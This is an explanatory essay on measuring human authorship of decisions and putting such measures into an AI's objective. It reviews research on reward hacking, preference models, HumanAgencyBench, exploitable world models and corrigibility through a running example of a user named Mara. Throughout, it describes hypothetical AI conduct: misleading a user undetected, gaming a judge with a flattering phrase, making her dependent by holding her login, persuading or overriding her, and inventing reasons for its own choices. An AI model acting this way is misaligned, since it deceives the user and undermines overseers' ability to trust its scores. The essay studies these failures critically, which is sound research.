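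*How users rated these conversations.* Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment on any of the three dimensions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had gone on to act against their values or adopt value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. People who choose to rate conversations may not be typical users, but the pattern suggests that training an AI on such ratings would discourage it from giving Mara advice she comes to regret, but encourage it to mislead her as long as she doesn't find out.

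Developers often train AI models with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI. They generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large groups. The rate of disempowering replies changed little as the groups grew. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so training for these general qualities may neither reduce nor increase disempowering replies by much.

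One remedy would be to reward the AI for replies that the judge rates as empowering, but the judge in this test sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An AI trained with this judge could learn to add the phrase to every plan it sends Mara, and she would still approve the plans unread.

### A benchmark for supporting agency

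In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test AI assistants on invented requests instead of real conversations. They chose six behaviours that they think support human agency and had a language model write 500 requests for each. A second language model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting points for listed faults. The table shows the average results for 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are an outdated guide to current assistants.

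| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | 39% |
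| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33% |

To check the judge, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, and the average person's agreement with everybody else was 0.32. People agreed only weakly with each other, and the judge was closer to the consensus than a typical person was.

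The six behaviours sometimes conflict, because supporting a user's unusual values means going along with her, while declining to make her decisions means refusing her request. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on supporting unusual values, at 25%. xAI's models were best at correcting misinformation and worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Any single score for agency would therefore depend on the weight given to each behaviour.

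The test for important decisions also assumes an answer to a question SHORTLIST left open. If Mara has thought for weeks and likes two towns equally, asking the AI to pick may be a considered choice about how to decide. The AI would lose points on the benchmark for doing as she asked. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action, which is hard to count as leaving the decision to the user.

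An assistant that answered every message with a question would do well in the first category, because every request there leaves out something important and there are no clear requests on which it could lose points for asking needlessly. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for the scores.

Better records would help a judge only up to a point. Imteyaz and colleagues argue that a log of who typed what can't show whether an idea was the person's own, or whether she could defend it if challenged. That suggests questioning Mara. An examiner could ask why she chose this town and what would have changed her mind, which would expose the unread approval in APPROVAL CLICK. But an AI rewarded based on her answers could make the choice itself and then supply her with good reasons for it. The test would also be unfair to people who decide well but explain themselves badly,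 and Mara shouldn't have to justify her decision to an examiner before she moves.

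## Putting a measure into an AI's objective

Many authorship measures began as descriptions. Douer and Meyer, for example, wanted to estimate how much the operator of an automated system contributes, and nobody in their model was trying to raise the score. An AI with the measure in its objective would try to raise it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to compute, from the task it approximates. If the objective counts Mara's clicks, the AI gets the same reward whether she clicks by reflex or after considering the decision for a month.

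### Three senses of "precise"

A measure can be precise in three ways:

- It is well defined if, given a causal model, the formula returns a single number.
- It is stable if every reasonable model of the same events returns roughly the same number.
- It is robust if the number is still right for the plans an AI finds by trying to make it large.

Most of the measures are well defined, although Douer and Meyer's share has no value when the outcome is certain. The degree of responsibility is well defined but unstable, since Mara's can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in STANDING OVERRIDE. Harms's formula was also well defined, but it wasn't robust, because an AI that ruined Mara scored higher than one that obeyed her. Developers who prove that a formula is consistent therefore learn little about what will happen when they train an AI on it.

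### Proxies that rank plans wrongly

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies robustness for rewards in general. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for how to act in every situation) in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

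That second result holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose it can clean the attic on half of all days and do nothing on the rest. This averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1, so the two rewards now rank these two options in opposite orders. The same arithmetic applies if we replace the rooms with three decisions that matter equally to Mara (her town, her job and her flat) and the measure covers only the first two.

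Skalse and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If an AI can make small changes in any direction to the probabilities of its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds even when only near-optimal policies are considered.

The theorem covers rewards that add up step by step. It doesn't directly cover measures such as empowerment, which compare what would happen under many possible actions, but those measures already rank some pairs from Mara's cases wrongly.

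A finite list of policies is safer, because at least one useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition without which it can fail. Suppose the AI can consult Mara on none, half or all of her decisions, where "half" means tossing a coin once to choose between the other two policies. The three policies then lie on a line, and any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls along it. Two such rewards must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders, so no proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still be safe.

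Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair as hackable even if the two disagree only about behaviour the AI would never discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition based on how people or existing systems already behave, which it calls the base policy. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable only if maximising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose Mara's current assistant sends her ten plans a month, and she reads eight before approving all ten. A new AI maximises approvals. If it can send at most fifteen plans and she reads nine, maximising approvals has helped, but if it can send two hundred and she reads three, the AI is hacking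 the proxy.

Researchers have used this weaker standard to look for remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out hacking relative to a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes how to train an AI against a set of plausible proxies instead of one. But if Mara already approves most plans unread, an AI that does no worse than her present assistant meets a very low standard.

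### When the model is wrong

An AI can also rank plans wrongly because its model of the world is inaccurate, even if its measure is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies. It proves that, if the AI can vary its behaviour slightly in any direction, every model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the true one exactly or one of the two rankings is trivial. Restricting the AI to a finite list of policies doesn't give the same guarantee for world models as it does for rewards.

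Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an AI can safely plan. Let ε be the largest reversal that developers will tolerate and δ the largest error in the model's probabilities after any action. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the safe horizon in steps is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Suppose the developers tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the greatest possible total. For a horizon of ten steps, ε is 1 and the model's probabilities can be off by at most 1.2 percentage points. For a hundred steps, ε is 10 and the limit is about 0.11 percentage points. Moving to another town could easily involve a hundred steps, and nobody can predict that accurately how Mara will respond to a conversation.

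### What an incomplete objective does

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when an objective omits something people value. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the community's wellbeing, but reward the system only for the first two. To represent limited resources, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

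Suppose Mara cares equally about her savings, her comfort, time with her father and making her own decisions, under the same limit. She starts with 2 units each of savings and comfort and about 6.8 each of the other two, for a total of 17.6. An AI that counts only savings and comfort shifts resources towards them. Her total rises to 20, when she has 5 units of all four, and then falls to 14.1 as time with her father and making her own decisions go to zero.

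Adding her decisions to the objective raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3. That is still slightly worse than where she started, because she has lost all her time with her father.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some quantity the objective omits can fall low enough. In Mara's example nothing falls below zero, which limits the damage.

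They also examine two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave everything the objective omits unchanged. Every gain on the objective can then be a real gain, but somebody has to identify all of those things or find a general way to limit the AI's impact. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. It also requires people to keep the ability to change the objective, which an authorship measure is partly meant to protect.

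### Compared with what?

Several measures compare an AI's actions with those of a reference policy. Harms used a policy of doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues used one of acting at random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare against a world where the AI never existed.

Suppose Mara's assistant took over her housing applications last spring and holds the only login. It carries out her decisions imperfectly, so her choice dependence is 0.60. If it stopped working today, her applications would lapse and she would stay where she is whatever she decided. An assistant that acted at random would carry out her decision half the time. If she had never had an assistant, she would have filled in the forms herself and succeeded in moving 90% of the time when she decided to.

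| Reference | Choice dependence under the reference | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing from today | 0 | Gain of 0.60 |
| Acting at random | 0.50 | Gain of 0.10 |
| The AI's absence | 0.90 | Loss of 0.30 |

A fixed reference makes no difference if the AI only maximises the gain, because subtracting the same number from every plan's score leaves the plans in the same order. The reference does matter if developers multiply the gain by something else, as Harms did, if they forbid plans that score below it, or if the AI's own actions can change it.

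Suppose Mara makes one decision a week, and the developers score the AI each week on her choice dependence minus what it would have been had the AI done nothing that week. The AI loses 0.30 points in the first week by taking the login. In every later week, her choice dependence would be 0 if the AI did nothing, so the AI gains 0.60. After ten weeks it has 5.1 points, while an AI that left her in charge of the forms has none. This reference therefore rewards the AI for making her dependent on it.

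The random reference depends on which actions developers make available. If nine of the ten actions ignore Mara, acting at random gives her a choice dependence of 0.10, and the same assistant's gain rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

The third reference is what would happen in a world without the AI, so the AI's actions cannot lower it. This makes it the best comparison for detecting gradual dependence. It is also the hardest to estimate, because without this assistant Mara might have used another company's.

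"Doing nothing" can mean different things. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) penalises an AI for changing which goals remain attainable, compared with a baseline in which the world stays exactly as it is. If Mara's application expires on Friday, it stays open in that baseline, but it would lapse if the AI really did nothing. Using this baseline protects her application, but it could also penalise the AI when another tenant takes the flat.

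### Using a measure without maximising it

The simplest alternative is a floor, which forbids any plan that would leave Mara's authorship below a set level. Above that level, the AI can trade her authorship for other benefits. With a floor of 0.6 on choice dependence, for example, it could lower hers from 1 to 0.6 for any such benefit. The choice of reference matters here too. The assistant with her login passes if the floor is the authorship she would have if it stopped today, but fails if the floor is what she would have had without it.

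Nayebi gets a similar effect by ranking five terms: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. The terms are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for violating the safety terms. Suppose the value of a plan to Mara ranges from −10 to 10, and developers want any loss of authorship of 0.1 or more to outweigh everything else. The weight λ must then be above 20/0.1 = 200. At a weight just above 200, a loss of 0.09 lowers the AI's score by only about 18, so the AI would still accept that loss for a gain of 20.

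Nayebi proves that failures are rare if the AI learns the terms accurately and plans well. The single-step version assumes that the learned objective is close to the true one in every history. A measure that scores a click made without reading as 1 instead of 0 breaks that assumption. Nayebi's deference term also gives the AI a full score for waiting for a response, even if the person doesn't understand what she is approving. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking now depends on how well the AI learns each term.

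Developers could also use soft maximisation, as Heitzig and Potham do. Suppose each extra bit again makes a plan eight times as likely, and the AI has a hundred honest plans with equal scores and one that games the measure. The AI chooses the gaming plan about 7% of the time if it scores 1 bit higher than the others, and about 84% of the time if it scores 3 bits higher. Soft maximisation helps against small errors in the measure but not large ones, and it makes the AI less likely to choose the best honest plan.

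*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for limiting optimisation. It proves that, for a broad class of methods, as optimisation pressure on the proxy increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction only once. When the true reward rises first, there is at most one best point to stop. Finding that point requires a way to measure the true reward other than the proxy.

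An audit could provide that check. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. Auditors could interview Mara, plant errors in the AI's plans or have another model read the transcripts, and keep the results out of training. The AI would then get no direct reward for protecting her authorship, so the audit might find a problem but not prevent it.

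Developers can still turn an audit into a target by accident if they keep training new versions of the AI until one passes. If every version is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first twenty passes is 64%.

### Ignoring some effects

Developers can remove an AI's incentive to interfere with part of the world instead of measuring authorship. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring actions only by their effects along chosen causal paths. The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for.

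In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

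Suppose an AI earns 10 points if Mara accepts its recommendation to move, and there is a 50% chance that she will. Running a persuasive campaign would subtract 1 point and raise the chance to 80%. An ordinary AI's expected score is 5 without the campaign and 7 with it, so it runs the campaign. If the objective holds Mara's wishes at what they would have been without the campaign, running it lowers the expected score from 5 to 4, so the AI doesn't run it.

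The same change gives the AI less reason to give her accurate information that might change her mind. It also doesn't stop the AI from overriding her. If the AI gets the 10 points whenever she moves, it can move her against her wishes without trying to change them.

Farquhar and colleagues also need a default action to predict how the delicate part would have developed. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding it at its present value. In a simulated recommender system, all three reduced how much users' preferences changed, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

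The method therefore protects people only if the delicate part is stable, meaning it is unlikely to change for the worse without a deliberate attempt to change it. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove. Also, when effects along particular paths extend over several steps, they are generally impossible to identify from experiments alone, so the AI would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

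### Writing the principle in words

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules. Their constitution for Claude describes acceptable reliance on the model as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". They suggest treating it as a warning sign of manipulation if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect that person to be upset if they found out.

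These principles handle several of Mara's cases better than the formulas do, and they don't require an equation that specifies in advance which variables matter. She would probably endorse letting an assistant fill in the forms in ORDER, but not letting it choose her town in APPROVAL CLICK. If she asked for two towns in SHORTLIST because sixty-four were too many, the AI can take that into account. She would be upset to discover a STANDING OVERRIDE.

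But the AI has to predict what Mara would endorse, and its prediction may favour its own plan. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than rules. Training on a written principle also requires some way to decide which behaviour follows the principle. If another model scores the behaviour, the AI can learn to produce what that model scores highly instead of following the principle.

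For a few severe harms, the constitution uses hard constraints instead. These restrict what Claude does but don't require it to stop others from causing the same harms, so refusing to act always satisfies them. A similar rule could forbid an AI from overriding Mara's decision about where to live. But if the AI already holds the login to her applications, refusing to act would also take the decision away from her.

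### Is a rough measure better than none?

The best argument for including a rough measure is that leaving authorship out of the objective effectively gives it zero weight. Even an inaccurate measure improves on that if it scores real decisions higher than imitations.

Suppose letting Mara decide is worth 9 to her, because she may make a mistake, and acting on the click she made without reading is worth 10. Her true authorship is 1 if she decides and 0 if the AI acts on the click. The table shows the AI's total score with λ = 4.

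| Measure in the objective | Mara decides | Unread click | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | Uses the click |
| Scores both 1 | 13 | 14 | Uses the click |
| Scores the decision 1 and the click ½ | 13 | 12 | Lets her decide |
| Scores the decision 1 and the click 2 | 13 | 18 | Uses the click |

The measure in the third row is wrong about the click but still produces the right choice for any λ above 2. In the second row, no value of λ helps, because both plans get the same bonus. In the fourth row, raising λ makes the problem worse, as it does for empowerment with the panel of 1,024 buttons.

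The best argument against including a rough measure is that an AI looks for the highest-scoring imitation of human authorship, not a typical one. Suppose it has twenty ways to get Mara's approval without her understanding the plan. Nineteen score ½ and one scores 1. The average is only 0.525, so the measure may look good in testing, but an AI that finds the exception can get full credit every time. The people overseeing the AI might also see its high score and decide they no longer need to check.

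The first argument is stronger for an assistant with a short, known list of options, such as booking a van with or without asking Mara first, because developers can test every option and correct the measure if it ranks any wrongly. If an AI invents its own plans, developers can't test the imitations it hasn't invented yet, and a large weight on the measure gives the AI more reason to look for them.
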